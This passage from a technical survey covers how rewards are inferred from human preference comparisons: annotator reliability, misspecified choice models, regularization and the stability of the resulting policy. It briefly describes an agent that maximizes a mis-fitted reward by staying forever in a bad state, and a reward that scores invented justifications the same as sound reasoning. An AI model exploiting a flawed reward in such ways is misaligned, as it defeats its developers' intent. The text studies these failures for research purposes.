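Annotators' errors affect an inferred reward differently depending on whether they favour one side. Choosing some labels at random has the same effect as flipping half as many at random, which shrinks the gaps between rewards. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the effect of dropping them on the average rating, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points if both halves gave equally many ratings.

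The link between inconsistency and leniency may partly come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how ratings and verdicts changed but did not fit a reward, and they say the effect of such filtering on reward models is an open question.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' preferences may also shift with their working conditions. People who spend weeks reading distressing material might come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from people in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing an answer by $\delta$, then that answer's overall win rate rises by $f\delta$, however many labels are collected. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, it rises by 3 percentage points. This increases the inferred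 reward gap by 0.12 if preferences were evenly split, and by 0.95 if the win rate was already 95%.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in clusters of 200 and the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These numbers are only illustrations, because the paper proposes an audit and makes five predictions but reports no data. It did not measure any change in the reward or any disagreement. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and little is known about strain among people who compare chatbot answers. Its most direct prediction is that annotators increasingly prefer unconditional support as they are exposed to more distressing content. Testing this would require records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

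### Learning reliability together with the reward

If each label carries its annotator's identity, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is while fitting the reward. Shejole and colleagues do this, as do Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Both give annotator $k$ a reliability $\alpha_k$ and assume that

$$P(\text{annotator } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

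An annotator with $\alpha_k = 1$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with $\alpha_k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\alpha_k = -1$ systematically prefers the worse answer. The parameter $\alpha_k$ is similar to the attention parameter in Xing's model, but each annotator has a separate value, which can be negative.

Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating each annotator's reliability with the rewards held fixed, based on how well the reward gaps predict that person's choices, and refitting the rewards with the reliabilities held fixed. In the electrical analogy, a comparison between similar answers adds conductance in proportion to the square of the annotator's reliability, $\alpha_k^2$, so an annotator with a reliability of 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as a fully reliable one. An annotator with a reliability of −1 provides as much as one with a reliability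 of 1, because the method can reverse the labels.

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of each annotator's reliability and the reward gap. Suppose the gap between A and B is 1 and three annotators have reliabilities of 1, 1 and −1. They prefer A 73%, 73% and 27% of the time. A gap of −1 with reliabilities of −1, −1 and 1 gives the same percentages. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, even though the reversed rewards rank the worst answer first.

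Hosseini and colleagues prove that two conditions together determine the rewards up to an added constant and a common multiplier, with a matching change in the reliabilities. Comparisons must link all the items, and annotators must be linked through shared pairs whose rewards differ. Requiring the largest reliability to have size 1 fixes the size of the multiplier but not its sign.

More data from the same annotators cannot determine the sign, so both methods assume that most informative annotators are reliable and build that assumption into their starting values. Shejole and colleagues start every reliability at 0.8. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal positive reliabilities and set all rewards to zero. The first step is then nearly an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which the majority determines the direction. Later steps raise the reliability assigned to annotators who agree with that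 direction and lower it for those who disagree.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators with a known reward, with 200 runs per mixture. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

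In a larger test with every possible mixture of ten annotators, starting from zero gave the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, the result was close to chance. A few comparisons with known answers could settle the direction without assuming a reliable majority, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest such outside anchors as future work.

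The gain can be large when some annotators are reversed. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one reversed annotator out of four kept a standard method's success rate near zero, while the joint method reached about 85%. The annotators in this task never judged the same pairs, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They were also simulated from the model the joint method assumes, which favours that method.

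When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers to FaceAge, joint methods held up much better than ordinary Bradley–Terry. On the original FaceAge data, their method ordered 79.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary fit. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, their method was 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary fit. In synthetic tests without reversed workers, joint methods did worse than the ordinary fit when comparisons were scarce, because they estimate more parameters from the same data.

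These models also treat a difference in taste as a lack of reliability. Suppose the two groups from the start of this section disagree in the same proportions on every pair. When the first group's share is 60%, the joint fit gives that group a reliability of 1, the second group −0.63, and A a lead of 2.2, so the second group's votes for B count as evidence for A. If the first group's share falls below about 3/7, the starting step should point the other way, and A's lead jumps from 2.2 to −2.2. The ordinary fit would move it gradually through zero. A method that protects the reward from saboteurs can therefore make it much more sensitive to the mix of honest annotators. If the groups disagree on only a few pairs, both will keep positive reliabilities, and the fit averages their preferences on those pairs much as before.

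### Errors in the assumed choice model

A single number per annotator is still a crude description of how people choose, so some error in the forward map will remain. How much it distorts the inferred rewards depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose annotators favour whichever answer comes first by 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even split into 52.5%. Ten equally good answers are numbered 1 to 10, and the interface always shows the lower number first. If annotators compare only neighbouring answers, the biases add up, and the inferred reward for answer 1 is 0.9 higher than for answer 10. If they compare all 45 pairs, the gap is only 0.18. Showing the answers in random order would remove both errors.

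Most general results on such errors concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions rather than from pairwise comparisons. The assumed forward map usually assigns higher probability to better actions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when this map is slightly wrong. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure the map's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities.

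Their first theorem is a negative result for continuous actions. For any dataset, assumed model and tolerance, there is a human who differs from the model by less than that tolerance in every situation, yet the squared error in $\theta$ exceeds half its largest possible value. The recorded actions are also the ones this human would be most likely to take.

The construction works because a single point has almost no probability. In one example, the dataset is a single number between 0 and 1. The imagined human behaves as the model assumes, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001, the probability density near that number is a billion times as high. If the affected interval is narrow enough, the overall probabilities hardly change. But someone who knew about this exception would conclude from the recorded number that $\theta$ is below 0.001, while someone using the assumed model might infer a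 completely different value.

Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely and prove a reassuring bound for smoother behaviour. They assume that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in $\theta$, with a curvature of at least $c$ in every direction. Then

$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence},$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred and $\theta^*$ the true parameter. The squared error is at most proportional to the divergence, so improving the model lowers the bound. The constant $c$ has the same role as the curvature in the bounds on label flips. With a divergence of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.14 if $c$ is 1, and 1.4 if $c$ is 0.01.

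The Bradley–Terry model doesn't satisfy this assumption when there are two or more gaps to infer. The log-probability of one comparison depends on a single gap, so it is flat in every direction that leaves that gap unchanged. A version for comparisons would need an assumption about the curvature of the log-likelihood over the whole dataset, so it would again depend on the small eigenvalues of the information matrix.

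Hong and colleagues simulated people who navigated a grid while underestimating how often they would slip, or while caring too little about later rewards. For one test in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. Small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward in these experiments. However, the only unknown in the reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments could not show errors growing in a poorly determined direction.

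Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to optimize. Their own measure, STARC, compares two rewards by removing the parts of each that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescaling the rest to length 1, and taking half the length of the difference between the results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites.

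The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose two answers, A and B, have true rewards of 0.01 and 0, and inferred rewards of 0 and 0.01. The squared distance is only 0.0002, but the rescaled distance is 1, the maximum, because the inferred order is wrong. If the true rewards are instead 1 and 0 and the inferred rewards are 10 and 0, the squared distance is 81, but the rescaled distance is 0.

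With their measure, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a reward error below 1, however small the error in the observed behaviour. This is because two different rewards can both lead to almost even choices, as in the case of 0.01, and a tiny change in behaviour is then enough to mistake one for the other. The same kind of near-tie made the top of a leaderboard easy to reverse. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can be in parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour.

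They also show that a slightly wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, rules out any guarantee of an error below 0.5. A reward can contain large terms that cancel over time when the discount factor is 0.90. If the learner assumes 0.91, about 1% of each term remains, so a term a thousand times as large as the meaningful part of the reward leaves a remainder ten times as large as that part. A wrong belief about the effects of actions causes a similar problem. But a wrong guess about how consistently people choose the better action is harmless, because it only rescales the reward.

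The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about rewards and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for bounded rewards with a unique best fit, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all rewards. A reversed near-tie is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that guarantees are impossible without restrictions on the reward, but they don't show that large errors are common. Both papers mainly study behaviour, so their numerical bounds don't carry over directly to pairwise choices.

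It is hard to avoid a wrong choice model by learning the model from the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites theorems showing that when a learner biased towards simple explanations infers a reward and a model of behaviour together from a single stream of data, the solutions always include some badly wrong combinations of the two. The sign ambiguity in the reliability models is a milder problem of this kind, since it leaves only two candidates.

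### When people value means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an error in the choice model for comparisons. People often choose something for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health. A learner that assumes the choice reflects only immediate enjoyment will infer that this person likes vegetables.

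Marklund and colleagues model an annotator who compares two short sequences of events. The annotator adds up the rewards in each sequence, plus the anticipated value of its final state, meaning the further reward they expect from there. The standard method fits a reward as if only the events in the sequence mattered. For pairs of single steps from the same starting state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the anticipated value plus a constant, provided the comparisons link all states and the data are unlimited. The method has then inferred how useful each state is for reaching the annotator's goals, rather than how good it is in itself.

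An example with three states shows how harmful this can be. The reward is 0 in a waiting state, −1 in an intermediate state and 20 in the goal state. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a probability of 1/15 per step and arrives in the intermediate state. It can stay there or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting. The best policy repeats this cycle, which takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

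The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. If we set the value of waiting to zero, the intermediate state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9, and these values become the fitted rewards. Going around the cycle then gives an average fitted reward of 2.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives 16.8 per step. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

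Even partial confusion between means and ends can make the agent stay in the intermediate state. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, a weight of about 13% on the value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, has this effect if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach again. With longer sequences, the standard method learns a blend of reward and value instead of the value alone.

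The theorem covers only this small example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in. The fitted reward in the example is unique and perfectly predicts the annotators' choices between single steps, so collecting more comparisons of this kind or testing on held-out ones would not reveal the error.

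## What does regularization stabilize, and at what cost?

When comparisons constrain a reward only weakly, the best-fitting reward depends on chance. A developer can prevent this with regularization, which means giving the fitting program a default, such as rewards close to zero, and accepting a slightly worse fit to the data. Regularization makes the reward less sensitive to removed, flipped or unlucky comparisons, but it also pulls the reward towards the default, whether or not the default is right.

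### The ridge penalty, one direction at a time

The ridge penalty charges for the squared size of the rewards. Instead of the log-likelihood $L(r)$ alone, the program maximizes

$$L(r) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Near the best fit $\hat r$, the slope of the log-likelihood is $H(\hat r - r)$, with $H$ the information matrix. The slope of the penalty is $\lambda r$, so the two balance when $H(\hat r - r) = \lambda r$.

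This equation splits into separate ones for the eigenvectors of $H$, which are patterns of reward such as a gradual drift along a chain of answers. Take a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$. Its size in the unpenalized fit is the true size $a$ plus a chance error $s/\mu$, where $s$ is the part of the chance wins that follows the pattern. Solving $\mu(\hat r - r) = \lambda r$ gives the penalized size

$$r = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\,a + \frac{1}{\mu+\lambda}\,s .$$

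The penalty reduces the error gain from $1/\mu$ to $1/(\mu+\lambda)$, which stays below $1/\lambda$ however small $\mu$ is. It also multiplies the true pattern by $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, which shrinks it. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) calls a function like $1/(\mu+\lambda)$ a filter. A cruder filter keeps the gain of $1/\mu$ for patterns whose $\mu$ is above some threshold and discards the rest.

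In the earlier chain of ten answers with 100 comparisons per link, the worst-determined pattern is the drift from one end to the other, with an eigenvalue of about 2.45. Setting $\lambda = 2.45$ halves both the chance error and the true drift in this pattern. The best-determined pattern, with an eigenvalue of 98, keeps 98% of its size. The condition number falls from 40 to 20.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the true drift. Since $s$ has variance $\mu$, the average squared error in a pattern is

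$$\frac{\mu + \lambda^2 a^2}{(\mu+\lambda)^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 2.45$, the penalty reduces this error if the drift between the two ends of the chain is less than about 1, and increases it if the drift is larger. The error is smallest when $\lambda = 1/a^2$, regardless of the eigenvalue.

Within one pattern, the penalty shrinks signal and error by the same factor, so it doesn't make the sign any more reliable. For example, at any $\lambda$, removing the two votes reverses the order of the near-tied chatbots A and B, which each faced C 1,000 times. The penalty helps when a gap mixes several patterns, where error from a badly determined pattern could otherwise outweigh the signal from a well-determined one.

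### What the prior supplies

The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any comparisons, that each reward follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The penalized fit is then the most probable reward given the data. With $\lambda = 2.45$, the prior standard deviation of the gap between two answers' rewards is 0.9, so we expect about two thirds of preferences to be no more lopsided than 71 to 29.

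In this reading, the best penalty depends on what rewards are typically like. Alberti, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the optimal Tikhonov regularizer for inverse problems*, prove a general version of this for linear problems. If the unknown has a known mean and covariance, the penalty that gives the smallest average squared error grows with distance from that mean, scaled by that covariance. It does not depend on the forward map, so for preferences it would not depend on which pairs annotators compare. They also show how to learn the penalty from examples of the unknown. But nobody has a sample of true rewards, so a developer has to guess the penalty.

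Regularization determines whatever the data leave open. In an earlier example, annotators compared A only with B, which gave a reward gap of 2.2, and C only with D, which gave a gap of 0.4. A very weak ridge penalty centres each pair on zero, with A at 1.1, B at −1.1, C at 0.2 and D at −0.2. This makes the solution unique, but A ranks first only because of the penalty.

Unanimous choices are similar. If B beats C in all 10 comparisons, the unpenalized gap is infinite. With the penalty, the two rewards are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, and the gap $d$ solves $10\,\sigma(-d) = \lambda d/2$:

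| $\lambda$ | Inferred gap | Predicted chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 7.84 | 99.96% |

The data show that B is better, but the reward gap of 5.83 mostly reflects the developer's choice of $\lambda$ rather than how strongly people prefer B.

### Early stopping

A program that fits rewards step by step regularizes them if it stops early. Suppose it starts with all rewards at zero and moves by $\eta$ times the slope at each step. In a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$, each step closes a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining distance to the best fit, so after $t$ steps

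$$r = \big(1-(1-\eta\mu)^t\big)\,\hat r .$$

For the chain with $\eta = 0.01$, the first step recovers 98% of the best-determined pattern but only 2% of the end-to-end drift. Recovering half of the drift takes 28 steps, and 99% takes 186. As with the ridge penalty, the poorly determined patterns are damped the most.

Abhishake and colleagues match the two methods by setting $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, but the match is approximate. Here, 41 steps correspond to a penalty of about 2.45 but recover 64% of the drift instead of 50%. For unanimous data, training ten times as long eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap, so the stopping time affects the result much as $\lambda$ does.

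Early stopping also has a default, which is the starting point of training. For a reward network, that starting point is a pre-trained language model with a new output layer, which is much harder to describe than zero. The features also change during training, so the formula is only a rough guide for such networks.

### Choosing the strength

Melnyk and Neumayer bound the total error by the sum of a data error and an approximation error. The data error is at most the noise level times the largest gain, while the approximation error is what the filter would cause even on perfect data. A stronger penalty reduces the data error but increases the approximation error. Jalnapurkar points out that an intermediate strength should therefore be best, and that the best strength falls as the data improve.

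If the noise level is known, developers often use the discrepancy principle, which chooses the strongest penalty that keeps the misfit about as large as the noise. In the chain, the log-odds of each of the nine links have a standard error of 0.2, so even the true rewards would miss the nine measurements by a Euclidean distance of about $\sqrt{9}\times 0.2 = 0.6$. The unpenalized fit reproduces all nine exactly, so it also fits the noise. The developer therefore raises $\lambda$ until the misfit is slightly above 0.6.

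Otherwise, the usual method is cross-validation. In its simplest form, the developer sets some comparisons aside, fits the rest with several values of $\lambda$, and keeps the value that best predicts those set aside. Abhishake and colleagues report that this works well in practice and, under certain assumptions, gives the best possible rate for prediction error. But the poorly determined patterns barely affect prediction error on familiar pairs.

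Neither cross-validation nor any other rule that looks only at the data can be safe in every case. The mathematician Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that if a problem is strictly ill-posed, no rule that ignores the noise level can guarantee convergence to the true solution as the noise vanishes. Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, gives a short version of the proof:

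1. Suppose such a rule exists. If the data happen to be exact, it must return the exact solution, since it has to converge when the noise is zero throughout.
2. Take a sequence of exact datasets, each from a different unknown, that approach some dataset $y$. The rule returns the exact solution for each of them.
3. Each of these datasets could also be a noisy version of $y$, with less and less noise. The rule can't tell the difference, so its answers must approach the solution for $y$.
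4. Exact solutions therefore converge whenever the data do. But then the inverse is continuous, so the problem was not ill-posed.

The theorem is less restrictive for preference learning than it sounds. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) notes that it does not exclude data-only rules for problems with finitely many unknowns, even very ill-conditioned ones, although the rules then depend on the number of unknowns. The theorem also concerns the worst case, in which the noise looks exactly like a signal. *Hanke-Raus heuristic rule for variational regularization in Banach spaces* (2016) proves that one data-only rule converges if the noise satisfies an extra condition that excludes such cases.

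Becker shows that the theorem also holds for random noise if its distribution can be almost anything, but fails for some known distributions. For instance, with Gaussian white noise and a smooth enough signal, a rule can estimate the noise level from differences between neighbouring measurements and use that estimate as if it were the true level.

### Is disagreement noise?

Comparisons seem to have an advantage here because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a single choice has variance $p(1-p)$, so the fitted probabilities imply the noise level. But this covers only sampling error in independent choices. How to treat disagreement between people depends on what the reward is supposed to represent.

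Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A to B. If the 30 who chose B have different tastes, the win rate is 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the inferred gap is 0.85. If the question has a correct answer and everyone has a 30% chance of missing it, the corrected win rate is 100% and the gap is infinite. The discrepancy principle can't be used to choose between these readings, because it takes the noise level as an input. Asking the same people again would help, since their answers would stay the same if they came from stable tastes, whereas independent mistakes would change some of them.

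The noise level also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to estimate. In the earlier example, where 20 people each gave 50 labels, the standard error of A's win rate was 7.9 percentage points as an estimate for the whole population, but it is about 1.1 points as an estimate for those 20 people alone. A developer who wants to estimate the population's preferences should therefore tolerate about seven times as much misfit in the win rate as one who only wants to describe those 20 people.

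A Bradley–Terry reward can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong preference that divides people. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each answer and found smaller reward gaps than when they used majority labels. A ridge penalty also shrinks gaps, so a small gap may reflect similar answer quality, annotator disagreement or the penalty.

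### Other ways to stabilize a reward

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains agents for robotics and other control tasks without a separate reward model. It learns the long-term value of each action, which implies a reward, and applies a ridge penalty to the rewards themselves. Comparisons don't determine a constant added to every reward, so without the penalty, training could push these values up forever. The penalty makes the solution unique and keeps the rewards finite. Results varied less between training runs than those of methods with a separate reward model, but Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the missing reward model, not to the penalty.

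Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon\ell'$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the recorded label and $\ell'$ is the loss on the reversed one. Unlike the earlier correction for known label noise, which has a minus sign in place of the plus and removes bias but magnifies sampling error, smoothing adds bias and limits how large a reward gap can become. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap is only $\log 9$, or 2.2, even for a pair whose labels all agree. But smoothing adds no curvature in directions that the comparisons leave undetermined. When preferences are nearly even, it shrinks signal and error by the same factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ in every direction, so it doesn't help with a badly connected comparison graph.

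In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) change the target instead. They observe that unanimous labels are common in small samples even when the true preference is moderate. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour A about half the time. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses an answer's average win rate as its reward, rather than the log-odds. For two answers that are equally common in the data, the reward gap is $p - \tfrac12$, which can't exceed 0.5. When the win rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, the IPO gap rises from 0.49 to 0.4999, while the Bradley–Terry gap doubles.

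The table shows how much each method's inferred gap changes when one label in a unanimous set of ten is flipped.

| Method | Gap at 10–0 | Gap at 9–1 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no penalty | infinite | 2.20 | – |
| Ridge penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 3.91 | 2.09 | 47% |
| Ridge penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.13 | 1.54 | 28% |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.20 | 1.52 | 31% |
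| IPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% |

IPO is the least sensitive, but it gives nearly the same reward to an answer that loses once in a hundred comparisons and one that loses once in ten thousand. That difference in loss rates may matter a lot for a rare but dangerous kind of answer. With three or more answers, IPO's reward also depends on how often each appears in the data, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

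Ensembles, which average several reward models, reduce the error from random starting points and the order of the data. If that error has variance $v$ and is independent across members, averaging $k$ members reduces the variance to $v/k$. The error from the comparisons remains, because all members learn from the same ones. Wide disagreement between members is a sign that the data don't determine a reward. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because models that start from the same pre-trained network may share its default.

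### The KL penalty acts on the policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does not change the inferred reward, because it is applied after reward fitting. Developers sometimes count it as protection against a bad reward, but if a few labels have doubled a reward gap, the gap stays doubled. The optimal policy still reweights each response's starting probability in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the inferred reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

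Azar and colleagues show that when the reward gap between two answers is infinite, the best policy never produces the losing answer, however strong the KL penalty. The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO), where $\beta$ converts between policy and implicit reward but doesn't penalize large rewards. They argue that the separate reward model in ordinary RLHF offers some protection because in practice it underfits unanimous labels, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. This would make underfitting a useful part of RLHF, although Azar and colleagues don't measure how much it contributes to RLHF's stability.

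### Adding information instead of a default

Anchor labels record whether a single answer clears a fixed quality threshold. Like a ridge penalty, they add curvature to the likelihood, but that curvature is centred on values the labels support rather than on zero. The accuracy guarantee for Fang and colleagues' method depends on whichever is scarcer, comparisons or anchor labels.

Fang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on reward models with 3 billion parameters. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons from the MultiPref dataset had an accuracy of 71.7% on RewardBench. Adding anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised this to 80.4%, and anchors from a Skywork reward model raised it to 82.1%. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 58.2%, and one of the other anchor sources lowered it to 56.3%. With comparisons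 from HelpSteer3, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P.

Since the anchors came from other models, some of the gain may come from the new model learning their judgements. The mixed results on PPE-P would fit that explanation. The experiment also measures accuracy, not how much the reward changes when the comparisons change. In a smaller model, half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as all of them, so the method can work with fewer labels.

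The same experiments offer some evidence on shrinking gaps. Training on the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of the majority label, resembles label smoothing, with the amount of smoothing set by how much annotators actually disagreed. On PPE-P, it improved the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) from 0.295 to 0.236 with MultiPref and from 0.285 to 0.267 with HelpSteer3. But always predicting 50% scores 0.25, and only the MultiPref model trained on shares beat that. The smaller gaps mainly made the models less overconfident.

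### Stable but wrong

The main objection to regularization is that it can make a wrong answer reproducible. In the earlier example, thoroughness and length nearly always rise together, and the curvature is 495 for the sum of their weights and 5 for the difference. If annotators care only about thoroughness, the true weights are 1 and 0. A ridge penalty of $\lambda = 5$ keeps 99% of the sum but only half of the difference, so on average the fitted weights are 0.75 for thoroughness and 0.25 for length.

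The penalty raises the chance that the estimated weight on length is positive from 50% to about 94%. A developer who kept the penalty and repeated the study with new comparisons would therefore nearly always find that people like longer answers, and might take the agreement as confirmation. The penalty even improves the estimates by the usual measure, lowering the average squared error of the weights from 0.20 to 0.18. Testing on held-out comparisons of the same kind would hardly reveal the problem, because the average loss differs by less than 0.0001 per comparison.

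Defenders of regularization can reply that every method needs some assumption where the comparisons don't determine the reward, and that a stated penalty at least makes the bias visible. The developer chose $\lambda$ and can report it, along with the fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ that each pattern keeps. The developer can also refit with other values of $\lambda$ to see how the penalty affects the weights. In this example, the average weight on length rises from 0.08 with $\lambda = 1$ to 0.25 with $\lambda = 5$ and 0.38 with $\lambda = 20$, so at least part of that weight comes from the penalty.

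This seems right, but it covers only biases that someone has written down. Early stopping and the choice of pre-trained network also favour some rewards over others, and there is usually no single number to report for them. A penalty also doesn't correct a wrong choice model, such as one that treats means as ends. Stabilizing a reward can also do more harm than a small attack, as it did in the label-flipping experiments of Yang and colleagues.

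A fixed penalty has less effect as comparisons accumulate, provided they add curvature in the direction concerned. In the example, we could add a hundred comparisons between an answer that is one unit more thorough and another that is one unit longer, with each chosen about half the time. This would raise the smaller curvature from 5 to about 55. With the same penalty, the estimate would then keep 92% of the difference between the weights instead of half, and the average weight on length would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04.

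## Does an unstable reward lead to unstable behaviour?

Users see a chatbot's answers but not its reward. Reinforcement learning maps the inferred reward to a policy, and this second map has its own stability. A large error in the reward can have little effect on behaviour, and a tiny one can change it completely.

### Ties and the KL penalty

Suppose a policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. If A's reward is 1.00 and B's is 0.99, it gives A, but raising B's reward by 0.02 makes it switch to B. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward where the best choice stays unique, but jumps at ties. If a policy divides its probability evenly among ten tied answers, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move 90% of that probability to one of them.

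The quality of the chosen answer is much more stable than the choice itself. If every reward is off by at most $\eta$, the answer with the highest inferred reward has a true reward within $2\eta$ of the best. Reversing a near-tie therefore barely changes the true reward of the chosen answer. The reversal can still matter if the answers differ in something the reward leaves out. Xu gives the example of a reward that checks only the final answer to a problem, which scores sound reasoning the same as a lucky shortcut or an invented justification that reaches the same answer.

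The KL penalty smooths out the jump. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

If every reward changes by at most $\eta$, the numerator changes by a factor of at most $e^{\eta/\beta}$, and so does $Z$. Each log-probability therefore changes by at most $2\eta/\beta$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this bound allows a probability to change by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. An answer with a probability of 1% could reach 2.7%, and two equally likely answers could shift from 50–50 to 73–27. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same reward errors allow a factor of about 22,000.

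Xu also bounds the total share of probability that moves. For a single decision with an entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, the share is at most $\eta/(2\beta)$, or 25% in this example. The same proof works for any reference policy.

Small reward errors lower the training objective (reward minus penalty) even less than these shifts suggest. In the 73–27 case, it falls by only 0.011, and halving the errors cuts this shortfall to about a quarter. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) proves a general bound on the shortfall, based on the squared reward error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning therefore needs less data. If the reference policy covers the possible answers well, halving a small shortfall takes about twice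 as much data, instead of four times as much.

### Errors that do little harm

Like the undetermined constant for each prompt, which cancels in $Z$, errors on answers that the policy almost never gives can be harmless, at least for a while. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy gradually. In their simplest case, an answer's logit (its log-probability before normalization) changes at the rate

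$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the current policy's answers. An improbable answer barely affects training because the first factor is tiny. An answer that scores below average loses probability, so it hardly matters whether a bad answer is slightly or far below average.

Suppose two rewards differ by at most 1, and only on answers whose total starting probability is $p$. Shang and colleagues prove that, for features of length at most 1, the policies trained on these rewards differ by at most 1% of their probability up to training time $T$ if $p \le 0.02\,e^{-10T}$. Here $T$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because $p$ must be below about one in a million at $T=1$ and below one in 24 billion at $T=2$.

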